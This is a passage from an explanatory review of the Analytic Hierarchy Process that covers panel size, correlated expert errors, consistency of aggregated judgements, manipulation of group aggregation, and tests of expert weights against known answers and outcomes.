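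Forman and Peniwati accept the odd result when the members have set aside their own preferences and act as one body, as a company's managers might. When members act as individuals with different values, the two recommend averaging the finished results. They also report Saaty's different advice, which is to average finished results for experts and comparisons for beginners.

For preference weights, calculating each person's result first is useful because it shows who would lose from the group's decision. For predictive weights, the better method is the one whose weights predict better, so neither piece of advice is enough to choose between the methods.

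### One expert or four hundred?

Saaty and Özdemir argue that one experienced judge can be enough, and that adding people who know less may only reduce that judge's accuracy. They give the example of a landlocked country, which is unlikely to have anyone who knows how to build ships, however large its population. When a decision needs several judges, they recommend no more than seven or eight. If it involves several specialisms, each can have its own group of seven.

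A small group of real experts is a reasonable choice, but the support for setting its size at seven is weak. One argument is that members can most easily identify the least consistent person, and bring that person's answers into line, in a group of about seven. But consistent members can still be wrong. The other argument comes from a 1975 model of juries, in which seven members would minimise errors in unanimous verdicts, but a panel that weights criteria doesn't have to be unanimous. The advice to rely on one good judge works only if the analyst can tell who that is.

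*What Is the Appropriate Sample Size to Run Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2016) treats AHP as a survey and arrives at very different sample sizes. It reports simulations of up to 400 people comparing three items, with random errors of a size typical of real AHP answers. The aim was to estimate every weight to within 5% with 95% confidence. Nineteen people were enough when the three true weights were equal, but even 400 were too few when the weights were 0.058, 0.278 and 0.663.

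The second result is less alarming than it looks because the margin is a percentage of each weight. For the smallest weight, it is only 0.003, which would rarely matter to a decision. Some of the error may also come from the scale, since the largest weight is 11.4 times the smallest but the highest possible answer is 9. Adding more people would not remove error that comes from the scale.

These recommendations apply to different questions. A hospital that wants to know how its patients weigh waiting times against travel needs a random sample of them, because seven well-informed patients can't represent the rest. If a council wants to know what causes landslides, surveying 400 residents would add little to the judgement of good geologists. Saaty and Özdemir similarly think that researchers can sample people's preferences as in any survey, but that questions about importance or likelihood require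 expert knowledge.

Even for preferences, the sample sizes from the simulations apply only to random samples. Four hundred volunteers from one clinic could give very precise weights that misrepresent the region's preferences.

An analyst may care only about how the options rank. *Replication Data for: Scenario-Based Sample-Size Requirements for Stable Hierarchical AHP Rankings* (Zeki, 2026) provides simulation code and data for working out how many people are needed for a stable ranking in different scenarios. The number should depend heavily on how close the options are. If one option is far ahead, a few people may be enough to identify it, even if their weights are imprecise.

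Some researchers instead stop adding experts when further answers no longer change the average. In *Comparing electricity generation technologies based on multiple criteria scores* (2021), 20 experts scored power sources such as coal on several criteria, and the mean scores usually settled after about five experts. According to the paper, though, a different group of experts might produce quite different scores.

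In *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel*, Akins, Tolson and Cole resampled ratings from 23 similarly trained experts in healthcare quality, drawing at random, with replacement, 1,000 and then 2,000 times. The results hardly changed, and they concluded that a small panel of similarly trained experts can be reliable. The test shows that the result didn't depend on one or two unusual members, but it can't detect a mistaken belief that all 23 share, because every resample would contain it.

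### Errors that experts share

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much shared errors reduce the value of a panel. Suppose that k experts are equally accurate, that their errors have variance σ², and that any two experts' errors have a correlation of r. The variance of the error in their average is

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

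For m independent experts it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts to which the panel is equivalent:

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

| Correlation between errors | 5 experts | 10 experts | 20 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

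If the correlation between experts is 0.4, five experts provide as much information as 1.9 independent experts. Adding fifteen more raises this only to 2.3, and no panel with this correlation can exceed 2.5, however large it is.

A correlation of 0.4 seems realistic for technical experts. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, analysed 40 panels with 698 experts who had answered test questions with known answers. For each question, he recorded where the true value fell within each expert's range of uncertainty. The average correlation between experts was 0.39. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, used a cruder measure, whether each expert's estimate was above or below the truth. The average correlation was 0.55 among eight experts in a nuclear-safety study and 0.32 among five investment managers estimating office rents. Kallen and Cooke could reject the assumption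 of independence in only about half of their panels, but the other panels tended to have fewer test questions, so there may have been too little data to reject it.

Broomell and Budescu cite higher correlations in *Why Are Experts Correlated*: an average of 0.60 among 13 managers and sales staff forecasting page sales at *Time* magazine, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and up to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These are correlations between the forecasts themselves, and they overstate the correlation between errors because good forecasts are similar partly because they are all close to the truth. None of these studies measured errors in AHP weights, so the right value of r for an AHP panel remains a guess.

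Experts' errors are correlated because the experts have had similar training, read the same data and use the same methods. This suggests that an analyst can gain more by adding different kinds of expert than by adding more of the same kind. Suppose the council already has five geologists whose errors have a correlation of 0.4, and adds five hydrologists who are just as accurate. If the hydrologists' errors are correlated with each other to the same degree but unrelated to the geologists' errors, the ten are equivalent to 3.8 independent experts, whereas twenty geologists would be equivalent to only 2.3. In practice the two groups would probably share some errors, so the gain would be smaller.

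Hogarth reached a similar conclusion in 1978, according to Broomell and Budescu. He showed that adding an expert who lowers the average correlation within the group helps more than adding the most accurate person available. This has limits, because someone who knows nothing about landslides may also make errors unrelated to the geologists'.

Cooke averaged experts' best estimates and found no sign that larger panels did better. If anything, their percentage errors were slightly larger. He advises looking for "better experts not bigger crowds". This result may not fully apply to AHP weights, because a few enormous misses dominate percentage errors of this kind, and an AHP weight can't be wrong by a factor of a million. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, which studied people's estimates of correlations, found that adding experts improved accuracy, though each addition helped less than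 the one before. Averaging only the experts who did particularly well individually improved accuracy the most.

### Why large panels look consistent

A combined table usually has a lower consistency ratio (CR) than the tables it combines. Pet-Edwards, Armacost and Nayani (1996), in *Exploratory Analysis of Mean Group Random Indices and Consistency*, studied an extreme case in which everyone answers at random. They filled in tables with random values from Saaty's scale, combined them with the geometric mean and averaged the consistency index over 1,000 repetitions. Dividing their results for five criteria by Saaty's usual random index of 1.12 gives the following CRs.

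| People answering at random | Average CR of the combined table |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.01 |

On average, ten people who answer at random will pass the consistency test as a group. The figures are nearly the same for any number of criteria from three to nine. Random answers favouring one criterion in a pair cancel those favouring the other, so every entry in the combined table moves towards 1, and a table of 1s is perfectly consistent.

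Aull-Hyde, Erdogan and Duke (2006) confirmed this in *An experiment on the consistency of aggregated comparison matrices in AHP*. In their simulations, the combined table always passed the consistency check once the group was large enough, however inconsistent its members were. They concluded that consistency is a "non-issue" for groups above a certain size.

If the members share a coherent view and make unrelated slips, averaging cancels out the slips and may well give better answers than any one person's. But a large group's combined table will have a low CR whether or not the members share a coherent view, so the low CR is not evidence that they do. Reporting only that CR is in effect the same as not checking consistency.

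Pet-Edwards and colleagues suggest stricter consistency limits for groups. For five people and six criteria, they would require a consistency index below about 0.02, instead of the usual 0.12. They also mention a 1988 proposal by Basak to test whether members' answers are similar enough to combine. Similarity is a separate issue from consistency, because a group can be consistent on average while its members want opposite things.

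Checking each expert separately is simpler, but the larger the panel, the more likely it is that some careless answers will pass. Rutka and Smarzewski therefore propose a limit that becomes stricter as the panel grows. They set it so that fewer than one person would be expected to pass if everyone answered at random. With three criteria and ten experts, their formula for random answers gives a limit of about 0.18 on Koczkodaj's index, which corresponds to a CR of only 0.004. The hospice group's answers score 0.44 on that index and would fail. Many careful experts would fail too, so the limit seems too strict, especially since an attention check could also catch random answers.

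### What published studies do

The best overview of practice is *Applying the Analytic Hierarchy Process in healthcare research* (Schmidt, Aumann and colleagues, 2015), which found 121 AHP studies in healthcare and examined the 69 most recent in detail. Only 50 of the 69 reported how many people took part. The number of participants ranged from 1 to 1,283, with a mean of about 109, or about 85 without the largest study. In four studies, a single author supplied all the judgements.

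The mean also mixes expert panels with surveys. Of the 69 studies, 44 asked experts, 11 asked patients or consumers and four asked both. Six didn't say who answered.

Their methods for combining answers also varied. Some studies took geometric means of the weights, others of the comparisons, and three took medians. Forty of the 69 didn't describe in detail how they calculated the weights, and 22 reported no consistency ratio. Readers of those studies can't tell whether a different rule would have changed the result.

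More recent studies often justify their panel size by precedent. *What Practitioners Really Think About Continuous Software Engineering* (2023) concedes that 29 responses may be too few to generalise from, but defends the number by citing studies that used 23, 9 and 5 experts. *Sustainability in the Public Healthcare Sector* also took its sample size from earlier studies, and recruited 23 Omani health professionals by convenience sampling (choosing people who are easy to reach). Such precedents show that journals have accepted panels of this size, but not that the panels were large enough.

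*Core competencies of rural practice for medical students*, which used 15 students in Taiwan, cites a guideline that 15 to 30 "homogeneous" experts are ideal. Similar experts are likely to make similar errors, so the guideline is poor advice for predictive weights, though it may suit a study of what one group of students thinks.

Studies usually select experts by experience or position. *Construction of a comprehensive value assessment framework for renal denervation therapy*, for example, drew on hospital administrators, cardiologists, purchasing decision-makers and senior professionals with at least ten years in healthcare. Such criteria exclude people with no knowledge of the field, and including several professions may add some diversity, but neither shows that the experts' judgements are accurate. *Development of Infectious Disease Emergency Response Competencies for Nurses in China*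 treats an "authority coefficient" of 0.903 for its 18 experts as a sign that the results are reliable. High authority may be a good reason to consult someone, but the coefficient doesn't measure whether their answers are correct.

For preference weights, the main concern in selecting a panel is whether it represents the relevant groups. If a hospital's panel contains only administrators, adding more of them will give a more precise estimate of what administrators want but won't show what other groups want.

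### Strategic answers

So far we have assumed that the experts answer honestly, but an expert who wants a particular option to win may do better by exaggerating. *Towards secure judgments aggregation in AHP* (Kułakowski, Szybowski and colleagues, 2023) cites a game-theory study by Sasaki, who found very few situations in which honest comparisons are an expert's best strategy regardless of what the others do.

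The geometric mean gives an extreme answer a lot of influence. Suppose the hospice group has five members, and four of them give the group's original answers, which put benefits to the patient (A) first, then benefits to the institution (B) and to society (C). Those answers are 3 for A against B, 5 for A against C and 3 for B against C. The fifth member wants option Y and knows that A favours option X, so he or she claims that B and C are equally important and that each is nine times as important as A. The combined answers are then 1.55, 2.34 and 2.41, which give A, B and C weights of 0.472, 0.355 and 0.173. Y beats X by 0.524 to 0.476, although the other four members would have chosen X without the fifth.

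An organiser could exploit the same weakness by adding experts to the panel. In an example from Kułakowski and colleagues, six experts all rank the first of four options highest, and the combined weights are 0.369 for the first option and 0.307 for the second. The organiser then adds two experts who want the second option to win and rate the first very low. The second option now leads by 0.335 to 0.266, although six of the eight experts still rank the first option highest.

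Taking medians would prevent this in both examples. If the panel uses the median answer for each pair, the hospice group keeps its original answers. In the other example, even with the two extra experts, the first option has a median weight of 0.359 and the second has 0.313. A median is hard to manipulate as long as most of the panel is honest. But it also ignores how strongly a sincere minority feels, which may matter a great deal for preference weights.

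### Giving some experts more weight

An analyst can give some experts more influence by assigning each expert a share, raising each answer to the power of that expert's share, and multiplying the results. In the earlier disagreement between 5 and 1/5, giving the first expert a 70% share changes the combined answer from 1 to 5^0.7 × (1/5)^0.3, or about 1.9. The shares can therefore decide the result, and each way of setting them favours experts with a different quality.

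Saaty and Özdemir suggest basing each expert's share of influence on education, years of experience and level of attainment in society. An earlier proposal by Saaty, which Forman and Peniwati describe, also counts past performance, effort and persuasive ability. Past performance is relevant to predictive weights if somebody has measured it. Social standing and persuasiveness are more doubtful grounds, because standing doesn't make an answer correct and a persuasive expert already influences the others in discussion. For preference weights, giving senior people more influence is a decision about power, and the analyst should present it as one.

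Someone must also assess the experts. Forman and Peniwati discuss a method by Ramanathan and Ganesh in which panel members rate each other, and ratings given by highly rated members count for more. This favours members with a good reputation within the panel. Forman and Peniwati point out that the method makes sense only if the people who are best at judging colleagues are also best at judging the problem.

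Kułakowski and colleagues propose two automatic schemes for limiting manipulation. One gives less influence to experts whose weights are far from the group's, and the other to experts who are unusually inconsistent. They reason that honest professionals should broadly agree, and that someone inventing answers to questions asked in random order will find it hard to stay consistent.

The consistency scheme would fail in the hospice example. The fifth member, who is the manipulator, gives answers with a CR of 0, while the honest members' CR is 0.033, so the scheme would give the manipulator more influence. Kułakowski and colleagues acknowledge that a person can be perfectly consistent and completely dishonest, but they think the risk is small when there are many options and little time.

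Weighting by closeness to the group would reduce the fifth member's influence, but it would also reduce the influence of an honest expert who knows something the others don't. Suppose four geologists with the same training give steepness a weight of 0.6, a fifth who has studied rainfall gives it 0.2, and the true figure is 0.3. The plain average is 0.52. Halving the fifth geologist's influence relative to each of the others raises it to 0.56, further from the truth. This kind of weighting strengthens the errors that most of the panel share and discourages the diversity that makes a panel useful. It seems better to ask experts whose answers are far from the group's to explain them.

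When nobody has tested the experts, giving each expert's answers equal weight is a sensible default. *Modeling Expertise in Group Decisions* notes that the people a group sees as most competent need not be the most accurate, and that research has often found the plain average to be surprisingly reliable. The case for unequal weights is stronger if the experts have first answered questions with known answers. Good results on such a test can justify giving someone more influence over a prediction, but not over what a group should value.

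## Have expert weights been checked against known answers or outcomes?

People using AHP have estimated areas, distances and other measurable quantities, sometimes very accurately. These tests show that the method can turn accurate judgements into accurate estimates, but not that experts can judge the relative importance of the causes of landslides or the aims of a hospital. To test that, researchers have to compare the weights with later events or with people's own decisions, which is harder to do and to interpret.

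### Tasks with known answers

In an early test, Thomas Saaty placed four identical chairs at different distances from a light and had people compare the brightness of each pair. By the laws of optics, brightness falls with the square of the distance. His chapter *Instructive Examples* gives the results for two sets of judges, his children (aged 5 and 7) and his wife.

| Distance from the light | Share of brightness by the law | Children's estimate | Wife's estimate |
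|---|---|---|---|
| 9 yards | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 15 yards | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 21 yards | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 28 yards | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The children's answers had a consistency ratio (CR) of 0.14, so applying the usual limit of 0.10 would have meant rejecting estimates that were within 0.02 of the true values.

Rozann Saaty's *Validating the Analytic Hierarchy/Network Processes* (2007) collects this and other examples. She measures accuracy with a compatibility index, which divides the estimated ratio of each pair of items by the true ratio and averages the results over the whole table of pairs. A perfect set of estimates scores 1. The table below shows four of her examples and, for each, the item with the largest error relative to its true share.

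| Task | Who answered | Least accurate item | Estimated share | True share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of five shapes | One person | Diamond | 0.131 | 0.149 | 1.003 |
| Drinks consumed in the United States | An audience of about 30 | Wine | 0.019 | 0.010 | 1.055 |
| Wealth of seven nations | Thomas Saaty and a colleague | China | 0.021 | 0.043 | 1.080 |
| Electricity used by seven appliances | Engineering students | Radio | 0.016 | 0.003 | 1.455 |

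These are good results for people working without data. Saaty and his colleague compared the nations from general knowledge during a flight in 1973. But the index stays close to 1 even when errors are large. With only two items, an estimated ratio that is 50% too high gives an index of 1.04.

Rozann Saaty removes the radio because AHP is meant for items that differ by a factor of nine at most, and the index then falls to 1.024. But she keeps the hairdryer, even though the electric range used about 14 times as much electricity. Analysts working on a real problem don't have the true values, so they can't use them to decide which item to leave out. She also states that all her examples were known successes, so the collection can't show how often such estimates fail.

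The shapes, which several later studies reused, suit Saaty's scale. The circle is 9.4 times the size of the triangle, 4.9 times the rectangle, 3.2 times the diamond and 2.0 times the square. Rounding all ten true ratios to whole numbers and taking the geometric mean gives weights within about 0.007 of the correct ones. Shapes with true ratios of 1.4 or 15 would be a harder test.

Comparisons between methods are more informative, because every method is tested on the same task. Millet (1997), in *The effectiveness of alternative preference elicitation methods in the analytic hierarchy process*, used the five shapes to test five ways of entering judgements. Direct estimation was the least accurate, followed by adjusting bars on a screen, then pairwise comparison in numbers, and pairwise comparison in words was the most accurate. This supports Saaty's case for asking about pairs, at least for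 a simple visual task. Participants were poor at judging which method had worked best for them, so an expert's confidence in a method is weak evidence that it works well.

The advantage of words over numbers is less certain. Wedley (2009) reports in *Fewer Comparisons* that Huizingh and Vrolijk found numbers slightly more accurate than words in a 1997 experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant.

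Cavallo, Mazurek and Ramík (2023), in *A comparative study on precision of pairwise comparison matrices*, tested how the form of the answer affects precision. They had 228 Czech and Italian students compare the areas of four shapes in pairs, with 57 students giving each kind of answer: a freely chosen ratio, a difference, a division of 1 between the two shapes, or a value on Saaty's scale. The freely chosen ratios were the most precise. The group giving differences saw shapes of different sizes from those shown to the other groups, so its results are not fully comparable.

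### When people know less about the subject

Bernasconi, Choirat and Seri (2010), in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process and the Theory of Measurement*, looked for systematic errors in a task that people couldn't do by eye. They asked 69 economics students in Italy how far five cities are from Milan, and paid them more for better estimates. The students chose the more distant city in each pair and judged how many times further away it was, in whole numbers from 1 to 9. Bernasconi and colleagues then fitted this curve to each student's answers:

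answer = r × exp(β × (ln r)³),

where r is the underlying ratio and β measures the distortion. If β is 0, the answers match the ratios apart from random error. If β is negative, the student understates ratios, and understates large ones most. With a β of −0.05, for instance, a ratio of 2 becomes 1.97 but a ratio of 7 becomes 4.8.

For 47 of the 69 students, the distortion was too large to be explained by chance. Most understated the ratios, and only four tended to overstate them. The distortion affected the weights more than random errors did, which limits how much extra comparisons can help.

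The experiment on distances from Portsmouth also produced weights that were too equal, but the scale's limit of 9 could have been partly responsible. That limit can't explain the Milan result, because the furthest city was only about seven times as far away as the nearest. Weights from two other methods showed the same tendency in Rezaei's estimation experiment. The hospice group's answers of 3, 3 and 5 would also fit this pattern, since consistency required 3, 3 and 9.

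The same 69 students also estimated probabilities and rainfall. In *Comparison Accuracy*, Wedley (2014) reanalysed their answers and measured how far the ratios between their weights were from the true ratios.

| Task | Average CR | Average error in the ratios | Correlation between CR and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances | 0.067 | 43% | 0.81 |
| Probabilities | 0.148 | 56% | 0.43 |
| Rainfall | 0.080 | 315% | 0.03 |

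Even on distances, the average error is much larger than Rozann Saaty's examples suggest, probably because Wedley counts every participant. On rainfall, the students were badly wrong but hardly contradicted themselves. A low CR was associated with accuracy on distances, a subject they knew something about, but not on rainfall. Wedley concludes that the person making the comparisons must be knowledgeable as well as careful.

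These data also bear on Saaty's argument that redundant comparisons improve the weights. Wedley calculated weights in eight ways, including one that used all ten comparisons and one that used only the four involving the smallest item. Judged by average absolute error, the four-comparison method was the most accurate, or tied for most accurate, in 81 of the 207 tables, compared with 18 for the full set. The four-comparison method was also more accurate on average than the full set for distances, but for probabilities the full set had the lowest average error.

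Wedley's 2009 experiment gave more support for making redundant comparisons. Forty-two students used a globe to compare cities' distances from Singapore, working with eight cities at a time. Using all 28 pairwise comparisons gave significantly more accurate weights than stopping after 11. However, the average improvement was only about 0.003 per weight, and the extra comparisons took each student another nine minutes. Two students became less accurate as they went on because they named the wrong city as further away in some of the later comparisons.

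### From distances to criteria

Anyone can see the size of a circle, but a geologist has to infer the influence of rainfall on landslides from many slopes that differ in rain, steepness and rock at the same time. The students failed even at the rainfall task, which was simpler because each city has a measured figure that somebody could have looked up.

Most known-answer tests involve a single comparison table and a single property. A real hierarchy combines several tables, and Bernasconi and colleagues warn that distortions at different levels may multiply. The tests also do not show whether the analyst has chosen the right criteria.

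For preference weights, the tests support only the claim that people can report a ratio moderately well when they have a definite one in mind. A hospital board may not have one in mind when it compares the importance of patients with that of the institution.

### Agreement with people's own choices

For preference weights, researchers can check whether AHP recommends what people would choose anyway. In *Does AHP help us make a choice?*, Ishizaka, Balkenborg and Kaplan (2010) gave 21 students in Exeter £15 each. The students had to buy one of five boxes of chocolates and kept the change. They ranked the boxes after tasting the chocolates, again after making their AHP comparisons, and again after seeing the ranking AHP calculated.

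The students had an incentive to answer honestly. Only three of the boxes, drawn at random, would be on sale at the end. A randomly drawn ranking, either one of the first two or the AHP ranking, would decide which of the three the student bought. Ishizaka and colleagues excluded two students who had not tasted the chocolates.

For the other 19 students, AHP came close. In 61% of comparisons with the students' own rankings, AHP's ranking was identical or had only two neighbouring boxes swapped. Twelve students put the same box first all three times, and AHP also put it first for 11 of them. The students' tastes differed widely, so the agreement is not due to everyone liking the same chocolates.

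Still, for 12 students, the AHP ranking differed more from their own three rankings than those three differed from each other. The opposite was true for only two students. Ishizaka and colleagues therefore advise against basing the decision on the AHP ranking alone.

The experiment supports using AHP to record preferences. People who make the comparisons will usually get a result close to what they already wanted, which is useful when a group needs to explain its choice or compare its members' views. The experiment doesn't show that the weights are accurate, because success meant matching the student's own opinion. If geologists with a mistaken theory of landslides made the comparisons, AHP would presumably reproduce that theory just as well.

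It is also a weak test of the weights. Taste had an average weight of 0.43, more than twice that of any other criterion, so a student's scores for taste probably determined much of the ranking. Quite different weights for quantity or brand might have produced the same ranking.

### Does seeing the result improve the choice?

Ishizaka and colleagues also argue that AHP helped the students to decide. Between the second ranking and the last, six students moved mostly towards AHP's ranking and none moved mostly away from it. Making the comparisons alone did not have this effect, since between the first ranking and the second, two students moved towards the AHP result, which they had not yet seen, and two moved away from it.

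The students may have learnt something, and some wrote that AHP had reminded them to give certain criteria more weight. But people might also move towards any ranking that a computer shows them. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could show some participants a false ranking and see whether they followed it as readily as a real one. In an experiment by Huizingh and Vrolijk on choosing a room to rent, participants were more satisfied with AHP's result than with a random selection. This suggests that they could at least tell the difference, although doing better than a random selection is a low standard for a method that takes an hour to use.

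In a larger experiment, *Are multi-criteria decision-making tools useful?*, Ishizaka and Siraj (2018) compared AHP with two other methods. They offered participants a £10 voucher for one of five campus coffee shops. Fifty people used AHP, 50 used SMART and 45 used MACBETH, in which users judge how much more attractive one item is than another. Each person ranked the shops before and after seeing the computer's ranking.

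By Ishizaka and Siraj's count, AHP helped 31 people and failed 13, and 6 cases were unclear. The 31 include six people whose final ranking was as close to their first ranking as to the computer's, and one who changed a ranking that the computer had reproduced exactly. Without these seven, the count is 24 to 13, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. SMART and MACBETH did about as well as AHP.

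Good location received an average weight of 0.185 from people using AHP, 0.204 from those using SMART and 0.388 from those using MACBETH. The three groups had similar backgrounds, so the method probably caused most of the gap. Each group still found its method useful, and the shops' average scores did not differ significantly between methods. A user's satisfaction with a method is therefore poor evidence that the weights are right, even as a description of that user's preferences.

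### Forecasts

A forecast is a better test of predictive weights, because it can turn out to be wrong. The best-documented example in Rozann Saaty's collection is a forecast of the world chess championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Viktor Korchnoi. Ten grandmasters judged factors such as memory, stamina and imagination. The resulting model predicted that Karpov would win by six games to five, which was the final score. Its makers had the prediction notarised before the match.

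The notarised statement rules out adjusting the model afterwards, but Karpov was the reigning champion, so many different sets of weights would have made him the favourite. Predicting the exact score is more impressive, though one match isn't enough to tell skill from luck.

In April 2001, the forecasters also used AHP to predict when the American economy would recover from recession. This version of AHP included feedback, in which the factors affect the timing of the recovery and the timing affects how much each factor matters. The forecasters multiplied each period's weight by its midpoint and added the results.

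| Time until recovery | Midpoint in months | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | 1.5 | 0.306 |
| 3 to 6 months | 4.5 | 0.206 |
| 6 to 12 months | 9 | 0.182 |
| 12 to 24 months | 18 | 0.307 |

The total is 8.5 months, or late December 2001. The recession officially ended in November 2001, according to an announcement made in 2003, so the forecast was about a month off. But both dates fall in the period to which the model gave the lowest weight. If the weights are likelihoods, as Rozann Saaty treats them, then under the model a recovery within three months or after more than a year was much more likely than one in that period. The average was close because the early and late possibilities balanced out.

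Some of her other examples are estimates of existing facts. In 2002, two business students used the analytic network process, a generalisation of AHP that allows such feedback, to estimate the market shares of six American cereal makers. They gave Kellogg 0.324 and General Mills 0.255; the true figures for 2001 were 0.342 and 0.253. These estimates are close, and Rozann Saaty reports that many students have done similar exercises without access to data. But people who shop for cereal already have some idea of which brands are large, so the students may have chosen weights that produced shares they found plausible.

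To find out whether the weights improve the forecasts, forecasters would need to register a series of AHP forecasts in advance, publish all of them and compare them with simple alternatives. For the chess match, the alternative could have been to ask the same ten grandmasters to predict the score.

### Testing a hazard map

Maps of landslide or flood danger are a stronger test than single forecasts, because one map contains predictions for thousands of places. The analyst uses the AHP weights to give each place a danger score, then compares the scores with a record of past events.

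The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen place where the event happened has a higher danger score than a randomly chosen place where it didn't. The AUC is 0.5 for a map no better than guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

Suppose geologists give steepness a weight of 0.637, rainfall 0.258 and rock type 0.105, while another map uses 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The six hillsides below are invented.

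| Hillside | Landslide? | Steepness | Rainfall | Rock type | Geologists' score | Rival score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 4 | No | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 5 | No | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 6 | No | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

There are nine ways to pair a hillside that failed with one that didn't. The geologists' map ranks seven of these pairs correctly and two incorrectly, because it puts hillside 4 above hillsides 2 and 3, so its AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. The rival map ranks all nine correctly, so its AUC is 1.

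The weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 aren't necessarily the true ones, because many other sets, including equal weights, also rank all nine pairs correctly. The comparison shows only that the geologists overrated steepness. A map with equal weights is therefore a useful benchmark for any AHP map, since it shows how much of the AUC comes from the weights and how much from choosing sensible factors.

The AUC also depends on which places the analyst includes. If we add three flat, dry fields with very low scores and no landslides, the geologists' map ranks 16 of 18 pairs correctly and its AUC rises to 0.89, even though the weights are no better. Two AUCs are comparable only if they are calculated from the same places.

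Researchers often compare AHP maps with statistical or machine-learning models, which learn from recorded events how to combine the factors. Such a model should usually predict better where the records are good, but the comparison can exaggerate its lead. If researchers test the model on the events used to fit it, it can score well by memorising them. Keeping some events back for the test helps, but holding back a whole valley is fairer than holding back a random selection, which will leave many test sites next to sites used to fit the model, with nearly the same slope, rock and rainfall.

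AHP can get an unfair advantage too. Geologists who study the landslide record before choosing their weights are, in effect, learning from the test events, and an analyst may revise the weights after seeing a disappointing AUC. Researchers and journals may also prefer comparisons in which one method wins by a wide margin, so the published figures may not be typical.

AHP could still be useful even if a learning model beat it in a fair comparison, because a learning model needs a good record of past events and some valleys have none. To justify using AHP there, it would have to perform well in similar valleys that do have records, with weights that the experts fixed before seeing those records.

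### Stated weights and actual decisions

A researcher can also infer people's weights from their decisions and compare them with the weights they state. In the hospice example from the first section, X scored 0.2 more than Y on benefits to the patient, Y scored 0.4 more than X on benefits to the institution, and they were equal on benefits to society. X therefore has the higher overall score only if benefits to the patient have more than twice the weight of benefits to the institution. A board member who states weights of 0.637 for the patient and 0.258 for the institution but picks Y has acted against those weights, unless something outside the model influenced the choice.

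A single choice only sets a limit on a person's weights, but a researcher can estimate the weights by regression from dozens of choices. In a 1971 review of this research, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported that people tend to overstate how much they rely on minor factors and understate how much they rely on the few major ones. Stated weights would then be more equal than the weights people act on, the same direction of error as in the distance experiments.

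Later work by Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty was more encouraging. They showed people several sets of inferred weights, including their own, and many could recognise which set was theirs. People may therefore know more about how they decide than they can express in numbers. AHP studies could use a similar check by showing experts the weights inferred from their past decisions beside the weights from their comparisons and asking which set describes them better.

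Inferred weights aren't necessarily correct either. If proposals that were good for patients were nearly always good for the institution too, regression can't separate the weights of the two criteria. The board may also have made its past decisions under pressure, or regret them. A gap between stated and inferred weights might mean that the members lack self-knowledge, or that they want to decide differently in future, and the analyst has to ask them which. When the weights are meant to predict an outcome, both the stated and the inferred weights can be wrong, because a geologist can consistently apply a mistaken theory for years.

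Repeating the AHP questionnaire after a few weeks would be a simpler check, and it needs no known answer or record of decisions. If a board member's weight for patients moves from 0.64 to 0.50 although nothing relevant has changed, a difference of 0.05 between two members means very little. The delay should be long enough for members to forget their first answers, or the second set may only measure their memory.

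## When can experts be trusted, according to research on expert elicitation?

Analysts often turn to experts because no good record of outcomes exists, so they can't test the experts' weights directly. Research on expert judgement offers two other ways to decide how far to trust the experts. Analysts can ask whether the experts' work has given them a chance to learn what matters, or test the experts on questions from their field whose answers are already known.

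### Conditions for skilled judgement

Daniel Kahneman studied errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions were often right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), the two largely agreed about when to trust a professional. The environment must be regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

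Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. Infections produce early signs, and the nurses had seen many sick babies. People who pick individual shares fail the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

The psychologist James Shanteau had compared professions in 1992, and Kahneman and Klein summarise his results.

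| Performance | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

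*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) argued that researchers who found experts heavily biased and those who found them highly competent were both right, but about different tasks. Most experts in the first row judge things that stay the same while they look at them, such as soil or grain. Most in the second row have to predict what people will do.

*The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) found that forecasts of temperature and rain were highly accurate, and that accuracy differed much more between tasks than between forecasters. Choosing a question that experts can answer may therefore help more than choosing the best expert.

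Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic forecasts, published in 2005, is the best-known case of experts doing badly. Kahneman and Klein report that his experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. According to *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of the study, the experts beat undergraduates but barely did better than someone who gave each of three possible outcomes a probability of one third. Kahneman and Klein blame the task because they think large historical developments are too complex to forecast.

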